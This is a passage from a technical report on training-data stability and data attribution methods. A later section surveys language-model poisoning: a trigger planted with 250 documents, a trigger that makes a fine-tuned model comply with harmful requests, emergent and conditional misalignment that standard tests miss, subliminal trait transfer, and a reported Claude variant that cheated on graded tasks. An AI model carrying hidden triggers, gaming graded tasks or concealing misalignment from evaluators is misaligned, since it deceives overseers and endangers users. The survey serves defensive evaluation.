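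Another method takes even less compute because it uses the saved checkpoints of a single run. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes the variation in benchmark scores among the last few checkpoints as a proxy for the variation between seeds, which takes too much compute to measure in large models. This gives a developer a rough estimate of the chance variation, but doesn't measure the effect of changing the data.

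Even one extra full-size run can be useful. Prastalo and Jablonka retrained each of their models once and ranked the test molecules by how much the two models' predictions differed. The 30% of molecules with the largest differences included between 58% and 100% of those whose predicted class changed in other retrainings. Their networks were small, but if the same holds for larger ones, a developer who can do only one more run could use it to find the inputs that most need further testing.

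## Can stability be estimated without retraining?

A developer can estimate how removing a training example would change a model by calculating derivatives instead of retraining. This is the main form of data attribution, which links a model's outputs to particular training examples. For simple models with convex losses, the estimates are often nearly exact. For deep networks, a method published in 2025 predicts the effect of random deletions well, but it provides no proven limit on how much the worst deletions could change the model.

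### The influence function

The influence function comes from the robust statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it to machine learning in 2017. Let J(w) be the average loss of a model with weights w on its n training examples, and let w* be the weights that minimise it. To find out how much one example z matters, give it slightly more importance and see how the minimum moves:

1. Add a small extra amount ε of the loss on z, so that the new weights w_ε minimise J(w) + εℓ(w, z).
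2. At the new minimum the gradient is zero, so ∇J(w_ε) + ε∇ℓ(w_ε, z) = 0.
3. Differentiate this equation with respect to ε, then set ε to 0. The result is H(dw/dε) + ∇ℓ(w*, z) = 0.
4. Solve for the rate of change: dw/dε = −H⁻¹∇ℓ(w*, z).

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of J. The entry in row j and column k is the rate at which the slope along weight j changes as weight k moves. For a model with one weight, H is the curvature of the loss.

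Deleting z means setting ε to −1/n, which moves the weights by about (1/n)H⁻¹∇ℓ(w*, z). The dot product of this shift with the gradient of the loss at a test point gives the estimated change in that loss. An example has a large influence if its gradient is large and the average loss curves little along that gradient.

For example, suppose a model predicts y as wx, with the loss ½(y − wx)². Four training examples have x = 1 and y = 2, and a fifth has x = 4 and y = 3. The best weight is the sum of xy divided by the sum of x², which is 20/20 = 1. The Hessian is the average of x², which is 4.

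| Deleted example | Gradient at w = 1 | Estimated change in w | Exact change after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One with x = 1 | −1 | −0.05 | −0.053 |
| The one with x = 4 | 4 | 0.2 | 1 |

In this model, the exact change is the estimate divided by 1 − h, where h is the deleted example's share of the sum of x². That share is 5% for an ordinary example and 80% for the fifth, so the estimate is least accurate for the most influential example. With thousands of similar examples, every share is tiny and the estimates are nearly exact.

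### What the estimates measure in a deep network

The derivation assumes that the loss has one minimum, that training has reached it and that deleting an example moves it only slightly. A deep network's loss has many minima, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. With 10 million weights, the Hessian has 10¹⁴ entries, far too many to compute, so software approximates the effect of its inverse. The inverse may not exist, so most software adds a small number to each diagonal entry of the Hessian, which is called damping.

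*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared the estimates with the effects of real deletions, measured by briefly continuing training from the finished weights after each deletion. Agreement was measured by rank correlation, which is 1 if both methods rank the examples in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. For a tiny network that classifies irises, the correlation was 0.97 with a penalty on large weights during training and 0.51 without it. On handwritten digits, for the test image with the highest loss, it was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 weights and 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper network. On ImageNet it was below 0.15.

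In the ImageNet comparison, continued training could also hide the effect of removing one image out of 1.2 million. When Basu and colleagues trained the network for two more passes without deleting anything, the loss on one of their two test images fell by 0.679.

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) traced the mismatch between influence estimates and actual retraining to five causes. Retraining starts from random weights, while the estimate starts from the finished ones. Damping in the estimate keeps the weights near their old values. The original training was incomplete, so retraining also improves the fit to other examples. The estimate is a linear approximation, and software solves the resulting equations only approximately. The first three causes accounted for most of the mismatch.

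They concluded that the estimates are fairly accurate answers to a different question. Let v be the finished network's weights. The estimates approximate the weights w that minimise

average D(w, v) − (1/n)ℓ(w, z) + (λ/2)‖w − v‖²,

where D measures how far the predictions on the training data have moved from those of the finished network, and λ is the amount of damping. In other words, the estimates predict what happens if someone edits the finished network to fit z less well while keeping its other predictions and its weights almost unchanged. Bae and colleagues call the solution the proximal Bregman response function. For networks trained on handwritten digits, they compared the estimated changes in test loss with three alternatives:

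| Network | Rank correlation with retraining from scratch | With further training from finished weights | With editing the finished network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

They deleted only 20 examples per network, so correlations between about −0.45 and 0.45 may be due to chance. Even so, the estimates clearly track the edited network much better than the retrained one.

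An edited network can still help a developer find mislabelled examples, but it is poor evidence of learning-algorithm stability because it is defined to stay close to the original network. If a small change in the data causes two training runs to produce very different networks, this kind of estimate won't detect the difference.

Later work often keeps the same target. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) scaled the method to large language models using the same kind of approximation. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) estimates the influence of groups of examples and also checks its estimates against the edited network instead of a retrained one.

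### Datamodels and TRAK

Another approach is to learn the effect of the data from real training runs. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues introduced datamodels in 2022, which work as follows:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training set.
2. Train a model on each subset.
3. Record each model's output on a test input, such as its loss.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts this output from which examples the subset included.

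The coefficient for each training example estimates how much including that example changes the output. The developer can then predict the result for untried subsets, and can reuse the same trained models for every test input. However, this still requires retraining, and may require a great deal of it. With 50,000 training examples, each regression has 50,000 coefficients, so the developer needs either a huge number of training runs or an assumption that most coefficients are close to zero.

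TRAK (2023) needs only a few trained networks. For each network, it calculates the gradient of the output for every training example and test input, then compresses each gradient into a much shorter list of random combinations of its entries. It treats the network as a linear model with these lists as inputs, applies the influence formula to that model, and averages the results over the networks. Compressing each gradient from 10 million entries to 4,000 shrinks the matrix to invert from 10¹⁴ entries to 16 million.

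The linear model's training problem is convex, so the influence formula works well for it. But the estimates are useful only if the real network responds to a deletion in much the same way as the linear model does.

### Differentiating through the training run

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) treat the whole training run as one long formula and differentiate it, without assuming anything about a minimum.

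A run with two steps shows how this works. A model has one weight, w, which starts at 0. The loss is ½(y − w)², the step size is 0.5, and the two training examples have y = 1 and y = 3. Multiply the first example's loss by an importance a₁ and the second's by a₂, both normally 1. The first update gives w = 0.5a₁. The second gives

w = 0.5a₁ + 0.5a₂(3 − 0.5a₁) = 0.5a₁ + 1.5a₂ − 0.25a₁a₂,

which is 1.75 when both importances are 1. The derivative with respect to a₁ is then 0.25, so the predicted weight after deleting the first example is 1.5. Setting a₁ to 0 and training again also gives 1.5.

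A real run has too many steps to write out, so MAGIC works backwards through it. It starts with the derivative of the test loss with respect to the final weights. At each earlier step, it reloads the weights and examples used there, calculates how much each example's importance affected the test loss through that update, and passes the derivative back to the previous step. Adding up these contributions gives the exact derivative of the test loss with respect to each training example's importance. MAGIC saves memory by storing only a few intermediate states and recomputing the rest. In practice, each test input takes three to five times as much compute as training the model.

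The method requires a fixed seed, so it predicts how one run would have changed. Running it with several seeds and averaging the results would estimate the effect on a typical run, but would take several times as much compute.

The training procedure must also be smooth, meaning that a slight change in the importances changes the derivatives only slightly. Ilyas and Engstrom acknowledge that many standard procedures are not smooth and that finding a smooth variant can take work. Their workaround is to train for a few hundred steps and analyse only the rest of the run, which leaves out the influence of the data in those first steps. An applicant who changes the procedure to make it smooth has to train the certified model the same way, or the analysis will describe a different algorithm.

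### Scoring the estimates against real retraining

Researchers usually evaluate these methods with the linear datamodelling score (LDS). They choose many random subsets of the training data, each containing perhaps 1% of the examples, and retrain the model without each one. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses on a test input, averaged over test inputs.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on a ResNet-9 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and on fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) tested it again on a ResNet-9 and on fine-tuning a language model with 92 million weights, using 300 retrained models per setting. Ilyas co-wrote both papers, so the second is not an independent check.

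| Method and source | Share of data removed | LDS, image classifier | LDS, fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier methods, in Ilyas and Engstrom | 1% | 0.25 | About 0 |
| MAGIC, in Ilyas and Engstrom | 1% | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| MAGIC, in Chen and colleagues | 1% | 0.91 | 0.995 |
| MAGIC, in Chen and colleagues | 5% | 0.78 | 0.996 |
| SPELL, 100 backward passes for 500 test inputs | 1% | 0.45 | 0.55 |
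| SPELL, 50 backward passes for 500 test inputs | 1% | 0.34 | 0.39 |

MAGIC's predictions usually get worse as more data are removed, because it has to extrapolate linearly further from the original training set. Ilyas and Engstrom saw its score fall when they removed 20% of the data.

The LDS also doesn't measure whether the predicted changes are the right size. If every prediction were a hundredth of the true change, the score would still be 1, but a developer who used the predictions to estimate stability would be wrong by a factor of 100. Ilyas and Engstrom found that the predictions of TRAK and of another leading method, EK-FAC, were not of the right order of magnitude. They had to rescale these predictions, but not MAGIC's, to show them on the same graph.

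MAGIC's main drawback is that it needs a lot of compute for many test inputs. Analysing 500 inputs takes 500 backward passes, which use as much compute as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs. An ordinary retraining experiment would use less, since each retrained model can be tested on all the inputs, but it would not separate the effects of individual examples. Chen and colleagues' SPELL needs fewer passes because it measures combinations of test inputs in each one and then reconstructs the separate effects. With a fifth as many passes, it retains about half of MAGIC's score.

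### Large language models

For language models, the high scores come from fine-tuning, where a developer can feasibly retrain hundreds of times. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) explains that because retraining is so expensive, researchers also judge attribution by how well it performs tasks such as tracing facts to their sources or choosing good training data. A method may do these tasks well without predicting how much deleting training data would change the model.

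*Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that LoRIF, a method from the same year, scaled attribution to models with 70 billion parameters by storing each example's gradient in compressed form. *Follow the Gradient* uses a simpler version to rank training documents by how closely their gradients match those of a target set. It leaves out the Hessian correction because only the order matters for its purpose, but a stability analysis would also need the size of each effect.

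Even the ranking of documents can be misleading. *Under the Influence* (2026) criticizes earlier studies of pre-training data for not checking whether high-scoring documents had the property that supposedly made them influential. For example, if a developer asks which documents taught a model about closed runways, a document might score highly only because it shares the question's style. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that repeated information and distracting documents, which are common in web text, make attribution less accurate.

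Different methods can also give different answers. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type of method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring applicants to name their method before they see results.

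### Why single-example estimates can miss group effects

These methods usually estimate the effect of removing a group by adding up the effects of removing each member. In the two-step training run, the predicted effect of deleting both examples is −0.25 − 1.25 = −1.5, which would leave a weight of 0.25. The actual weight is 0, because no training takes place. The error comes from the term −0.25a₁a₂, which depends on both examples together.

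The influence function's errors can be much larger when examples duplicate each other. Suppose the regression has two copies of the example with x = 4 and y = 3, alongside the four ordinary ones, so that the best weight is 0.89. Deleting one copy raises the weight only to 1.00, because the other copy still keeps it low. Deleting both raises it to 2.00. The influence function predicts an increase of 0.06 for each copy, or 0.12 for the pair, which is about a ninth of the true increase of 1.11.

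Random deletions rarely expose this problem. If a fact appears in ten documents, randomly removing 1% of a large data set will almost never remove all ten. A method can therefore have an excellent LDS and still mispredict the effect of removing all ten. Real data errors often affect related examples, such as all the images from one faulty camera.

*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) accounts for interactions between examples. Gunn's test case is microgpt, a tiny language model that learns to produce names. He deleted all 18 names containing the letter "x" and measured the loss on the name "max". Adding up the effects of deleting each name individually did not predict this loss accurately, so he had to include interactions between two, three or more names.

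A data set with a million examples has about 500 billion pairs, too many to store the effect of each. Gunn's method runs the training calculation with random combinations of changes to the examples' importances and stores a compressed summary of the effects at every order. The developer can then use the summary to predict how removing any small group of examples would affect the result on any test input.

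Gunn proves that when d examples are removed, the prediction error is at most ε × α(4√d) with probability at least 1 − δ. The function α limits how large the interactions can be. Gunn calls this limit "stability", but it is a much more detailed condition than learning-algorithm stability, and he assumes it rather than proving it. His experiments suggest that microgpt satisfies the condition, but he did not investigate how α changes with the size of the model or the data set.

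With the constants in the proof, the guarantee also requires about 80,000 modified training runs for ε = 0.1 and δ = 1%. Gunn used 500 in his experiment, which gave useful predictions but not that guarantee.

### Searching for a small subset that reverses a conclusion

A developer may want to find the most damaging deletion rather than a typical one, but there are usually too many subsets of the training data to try them all.

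Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, use influence functions to speed up the search:

1. Calculate how much removing each observation would change the result.
2. Sort the observations by this estimate.
3. Starting with the most influential, add observations to the list until their combined estimated effect reverses the conclusion.
4. Repeat the original analysis once without them, to check.

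They applied this to a randomised trial of small loans in Mexico that covered about 16,500 households. The original regression estimated that access to the loans reduced business profits by $4.55 every two weeks, with a standard error of $5.88, so the effect was not statistically significant. The influence function predicted that removing one particular household would raise the estimate by $4.95, to a gain of $0.40, and rerunning the regression without that household gave $0.40. Removing 15 households changed the estimate to a statistically significant gain of $7.03, with a standard error of $2.55.

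Deleting households at random would almost certainly have missed this, since there are about 10⁵¹ ways to choose 15 households from 16,500. The result doesn't show that the 15 households' data are wrong. Broderick and colleagues advise researchers to keep such a finding but be more cautious about applying it to slightly different populations.

Standard errors don't measure this kind of sensitivity. If the influence estimates follow a bell curve, removing the 1% of 16,500 observations that most favour a result moves it by about 3.4 standard errors. With 1.65 million observations, removing the most favourable 1% moves it by about 34 standard errors, because the standard error shrinks as the data grow while the effect of removing a fixed share does not. But Broderick and colleagues found that some conclusions survived removing 5% or even 10% of the data.

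Step 4 confirms any reversal the search finds, but the search can miss some. In the regression with duplicated examples, a search for two deletions that raise the weight above 1.5 would predict a weight of at most 1.01, but deleting both copies raises it to 2.00. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023) applies the method to gene data and notes that the approximation works best for small subsets.

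Rubinstein and Hopkins's certificates can prove that the search has missed no subset below a certain size. They work for ordinary linear regression but not for deep networks.

### Using the estimates under LM-11

For a single test image and a fixed seed, one MAGIC pass through a training run on 50,000 examples estimates the effect of deleting each example. Measuring these effects by retraining would take 50,001 runs. The average size of the estimates indicates how much a typical deletion matters for that image, and the largest estimates identify the examples that most affect its classification. But the published scores come from removing random groups of examples, so an applicant should check some of the single-example estimates by retraining.

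The applicant could estimate the effect of a labelling error in a similar way. The corrected example would enter the training run with an importance of 0, and the software would calculate the effect of raising its importance to 1 while lowering the mislabelled example's importance to 0.

These estimates would make retraining experiments more informative. An applicant who removes 50 of 50,000 images at random has a 0.1% chance of including any particular one. Removing the 50 with the largest estimated effects in the same direction is a much harder test of stability. If the model's answers change substantially, the applicant has found an instability and knows which images to examine.

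If they don't change, a more damaging set may still exist, partly because derivatives miss sudden jumps. For the algorithm that switches between two fixed models when the number of training examples changes from even to odd, every influence estimate is zero, because changing an example's weight doesn't change the number of examples. Similarly, if a class had exactly ten images, derivatives would miss a rule that drops any class with fewer than ten, even though deleting one image would remove the whole class. The applicant has to look for such a rule in the code or trigger it by deleting an image and retraining.

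## How much can a small change in training data alter a language model's behaviour?

A language model's behaviour in safety-relevant cases can change a great deal while its average performance stays almost the same. Retraining on a new random selection of documents usually moves average benchmark scores by less than a percentage point. But in experiments since 2025, researchers have altered models' behaviour with 250 chosen documents, with a few thousand examples of bad code, and with lists of numbers that seem unrelated to the trait they pass on. These experiments changed many examples deliberately, rather than single examples at random, so their results are relevant to only some definitions of stability.

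### Two hundred and fifty documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on planted training data, run by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The experiment tested one narrow behaviour, which was to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, usually on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, though some of the smaller models got half or twice as much. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents. They trained 72 models in total, using three random seeds for each combination of model size, amount of text and number of planted documents.

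The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but did not work reliably at any size with 100. Souly and colleagues judged success by how much perplexity (how unpredictable a text is) rose after the trigger. An increase of 50 meant visibly degraded text, and by the end of training the increase was above 200 at every size.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is a very different share of each training set:

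| Model size | Training tokens | Planted share | Planted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 1 in 29,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 1 in 95,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 1 in 333,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1 in 619,000 |

If the attack had needed the same share at every size, the largest model would have required about 5,400 documents.

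Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Success depended mainly on the number of planted examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Without the trigger, the models still refused harmful requests and their scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed, so a developer who compared only those scores would have missed the effect of the planted data.

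Anthropic warns in its summary of the study that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, such as writing vulnerable code, which earlier researchers found harder to plant. The largest model in the study is about one-fiftieth the size of DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model with 671 billion parameters.

The study also did not test whether behaviour planted in pre-training survives the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. When Souly and colleagues continued pre-training on clean text, a similar planted behaviour slowly weakened. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, can remove much of the effect. In its smallest model, with 65 million parameters, planted text raised the preference for one of two alternatives by 18.6 percentage points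 before instruction tuning and 7.4 points after it, so about 40% of the effect remained. In models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, less than 15% remained. But a general preference may be easier to remove than a response to a rare trigger, because ordinary training examples seldom contain the trigger.

### Why averages miss the change

Average quality depends on the share of bad data, not the number of bad documents. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models with various shares of corrupted text and compared each with a clean twin. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text was approximately

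Δ = Cε^a,

where ε is the corrupted share, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it trains.

A simple theory predicts that the exponent a is 2. If the loss is smooth and training has reached its minimum, a corrupted share ε moves the weights by a distance proportional to ε. The slope at the minimum is zero, so the loss rises in proportion to ε², and halving the corruption cuts the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and Halder and colleagues suggest that rare but informative examples may be the reason. For any positive exponent, the damage to average quality still shrinks as the corrupted share falls, whereas the trigger worked as well at a corrupted share of 0.00016% as at 0.0035%.

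An average safety score can hide a local failure in the same way. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proves that fine-tuning can satisfy a limit on the average loss of safety while making a model worse on a sizeable fraction of safety prompts. Suppose the loss rises by 1 on 50 prompts and falls by 0.05 on the other 950. The average rises by only 0.0025, but the model is much less safe on 5% of the prompts.

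Even harmless data can make a model less safe. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models on 14,624 ordinary questions and answers, with all safety-related questions left out (*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, 2025). Fine-tuning substantially increased the share of 440 unsafe requests that the models fulfilled, for both models and both data sets tested.

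They also repeated each run with five seeds. In the most extreme case, one model fulfilled 73% of the unsafe requests and another, fine-tuned on the same data, 82%, a difference of about 40 requests. Part of that difference comes from chance in generating the answers.

Fine-tuning did much less harm when Fraser and colleagues replaced the human-written answers with answers the model itself had produced. The loss of safety therefore came mainly from the content or format of the human-written answers, not from the fine-tuning process itself.

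### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not do this. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

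How often a model gives misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected because the results were interesting, but 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

Training data other than insecure code can also cause misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) wrote 6,000 requests in each of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each request they produced a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. GPT-4o became misaligned after training on either kind of wrong answer, in every field and with each of three random seeds, but not after training on the correct answers. Subtly wrong answers had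 a slightly larger effect, which is a problem for developers who rely on reviewers to catch bad data.

Other models are less susceptible. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, with two seeds each. They scored answers from 0 to 10 for alignment and measured how much lower the insecure-code model scored:

| Model | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed |
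|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, 671 billion parameters | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| Seven other models | No emergent misalignment | No emergent misalignment |

Only the first two models showed a significant effect with both seeds. The other three in the named rows may be more consistent than they look, since Llama's non-significant gap of 0.99 is almost the same as Qwen3-235B's significant gap of 1.02. Two seeds are too few to estimate how much the effect varies by chance.

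Some other replications found even less misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a study of open models in which well under 1% of answers were misaligned. But other data may still misalign a model that insecure code barely affects. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead, all 12 models they tested became misaligned. This spread is less surprising, because medical advice is closer than insecure code to the test questions about harm and safety.

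The overall rate also doesn't show which kinds of misalignment have appeared. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open models after fine-tuning on each of 13 data sets. They measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery, on 3,202 test items. They left out items from the same field as the training data and checked whether the models had just become less capable. Fine-tuning on the same prompts with good answers had almost no effect, so the bad answers caused the misalignment. Models with nearly the same overall rate could differ widely in their rates of each behaviour, but some of these differences may be due to chance because the study used only one seed per combination.

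The effects of bad training data do not always spread this far. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, a blog post on Astral Codex Ten, describes an August 2026 experiment in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most flawed tasks it could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model cheated on graded tasks but was no worse than the ordinary version on alignment tests that did not involve grading. For instance, it refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the prompt presented the request as a graded task.

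### Removing the misalignment or hiding it

Developers can often reduce emergent misalignment without giving up fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein saved the model several times during training and looked for the last version without significant misalignment. In five of the seven runs that ended with misaligned models, that version had already learned at least 90% of the coding task. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule instead, but found no strong run that was better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. Stopping early may therefore work partly because the model fits the bad data less closely.

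Adding a small amount of safe data can also reduce misalignment. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that mixing in as little as 5% carefully chosen safe examples reduced misalignment on general questions while the model still learned its narrow task. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment after training on insecure code.

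Standard test questions may miss some of the misalignment, so the effect may be less fragile than these results suggest. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. The 20% that contained fish also contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, and it was as truthful as before on a standard test. But when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

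The same thing happened when they mixed insecure code with harmless conversations. They tested the models with ordinary questions and then repeated the questions with an instruction to answer in a format that resembled code:

| Model | Insecure code in training | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, code-like format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
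| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Even after further fine-tuning on 10,000 harmless conversations, a model could pass the ordinary tests and still give misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the insecure training data.

The average misalignment rate in the code-like format rose steadily with the share of insecure code, but misalignment on some individual questions peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three shares to check this, and the difference was too large to be chance. So a developer can't assume that a model trained on a little bad data is safer on every question than one trained on a lot.

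To find this kind of change, the developer has to test the model on prompts that resemble the suspect examples, because general safety questions may not reveal it. If a runway-inspection assistant learned from a batch of faulty reports, for example, the test prompts should include the wording and layout of those reports.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The developer may not be able to identify suspect examples by reading them. Cloud and colleagues described such a case in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a properly formatted list of numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. When prompted for its favourite animal, the student often gave the same answer as the teacher.

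Cloud and colleagues explained this by the student and teacher starting from the same weights. A simplified version of their argument runs as follows:

1. Let the student's weights be w and the teacher's be w + d, where d is the small change that gave the teacher its trait.
2. On any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jd, where J is the table of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights.
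3. One step of gradient descent on half the squared difference, with step size η, moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJd.
4. The dot product of this movement with d is η‖Jd‖², which is never negative.

So whatever the inputs are, learning to imitate the teacher never moves the student away from the teacher along d, and usually moves it closer. It doesn't follow that every trait must transfer, because the student may move closer to the teacher in ways that don't affect the trait. If the two models start from unrelated weights, d is not small and step 2 fails.

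Transfer is indeed much stronger between copies of the same model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of experiments with small models that differed in known ways. They counted a student as a success if its preference for the target animal was stronger than that of every control student:

| What teacher and student share | Successful students | Median increase among successes, in percentage points |
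|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither initial weights nor data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

The medians exclude unsuccessful students, so they overstate the typical effect. Still, every row has far more successes than chance would produce, so a shared starting point strengthens the transfer but is not necessary for it. This contradicts *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), which argues that shared initial weights are required.

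Larger models show a similar contrast. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model prompted to love cats wrote a million number sequences. A student model built on the same Qwen model and trained on these sequences then named the cat as its favourite animal in 57% to 80% of answers. A Llama student trained on the same sequences did so in a few percent of answers, up from none of 1,000 before training.

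Abilities, like preferences, can pass from one model to another. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to count letters, then had it answer general instructions. When a second copy of the original model was trained on those answers, its letter-counting accuracy rose by 32.5 percentage points, to 59.8%. A different base model trained on the same answers scored 9.5%, almost the same as its control's 9.3%, although it could learn the task when trained on it directly.

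Attempts to reproduce subliminal learning have had mixed results. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed it in Qwen and Gemma models but found essentially no effect in Ministral. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1. In the Qwen and Gemma models they studied, it occurred with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. However, Tang and colleagues observed transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model, so LoRA can't fully explain the effect.

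Nief and colleagues also found that the trait often disappears when the model's standing instructions change. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when given the same instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% when given none, not far above the 8.9% before fine-tuning. As with conditional misalignment, a developer who tests the model in only one setting may miss the change.

### Which kinds of stability do these results test?

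If a training algorithm has uniform stability β, under the worst-case definition of stability, adding the 250 poisoned documents can change the probability that the model writes gibberish after the trigger by at most 250β. Souly and colleagues measured perplexity instead, but if the documents raised the probability from nearly 0 to nearly 1, β must be at least about 1/250, or 0.004.

More clean data did not lower this figure in the experiments, although Bousquet and Elisseeff's standard requires β to shrink in proportion to 1/n. If the 13-billion-parameter model's training documents were as long as the planted ones, it was trained on about 155 million documents. If β were 1/n, 250 documents could have changed the probability by at most 0.0000016.

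A network that fits every label is not uniformly stable, because changing the label of a training example changes the network's output on that same input. The poisoning result shows that a few documents can also change a model's response to prompts that appear nowhere in the training data, as long as the prompts contain the trigger.

The result is compatible with on-average stability and (ε, δ)-stability, which concern randomly drawn examples and inputs. A randomly chosen web document is very unlikely to come from an attacker, and an ordinary prompt is very unlikely to contain the trigger. An algorithm could therefore satisfy either definition with a tiny ε and δ and still be easy to poison.

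Emergent misalignment is compatible with uniform stability because so many examples change at once. The secure and insecure data sets have different answers to every coding request. If each of n replacements changes the probability of a misaligned answer by at most 1/n, all n together can change it from 0 to 1. In the mixing experiment, about a fifth of the examples differ between training on 20% insecure code and training on none, so the same bound limits the change to about 0.2. GPT-4.1's rate of 31.2% is above that, but if its rate was near zero without insecure code, a bound per replacement (β) of 1.6/n would allow it. To find out whether β shrinks in proportion to 1/n, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with the same shares of insecure code and much larger data sets.

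Emergent misalignment shows that the effect of training examples can spread to very different inputs. A developer who measured on-average stability on inputs drawn from the training distribution would miss this, because a set of coding requests contains no questions about historical figures or boredom. The developer has to measure stability on the inputs the model will receive in use.

Subliminal learning also involves replacing the whole fine-tuning set, so it does not contradict any of the formal definitions. They count how many examples differ, and here all of them do, even though a reader might consider two sets of random-looking numbers nearly identical. This shows the risk of judging the size of a data change by its meaning. Nief and colleagues report a finding that is closer to an ordinary stability test. Generating a fresh set of numbers from the same teacher changed the strength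 of the effect much more than changing the training seed did.

None of these experiments measures what happens when a single ordinary example changes. Speck and Shepard's experiment comes closest, and by the end of training they could no longer detect which passage a model had read. This is consistent with the poisoning result, since one passage may leave no measurable trace while 250 documents that all teach the same response reliably leave one. An applicant who tests stability by changing scattered examples at random would miss the effect of many related examples. To detect it, the applicant has to change related examples together, such as everything from one supplier or one labelling team, and then test the model on inputs that resemble them.

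## Can training be made stable by design, and at what cost?

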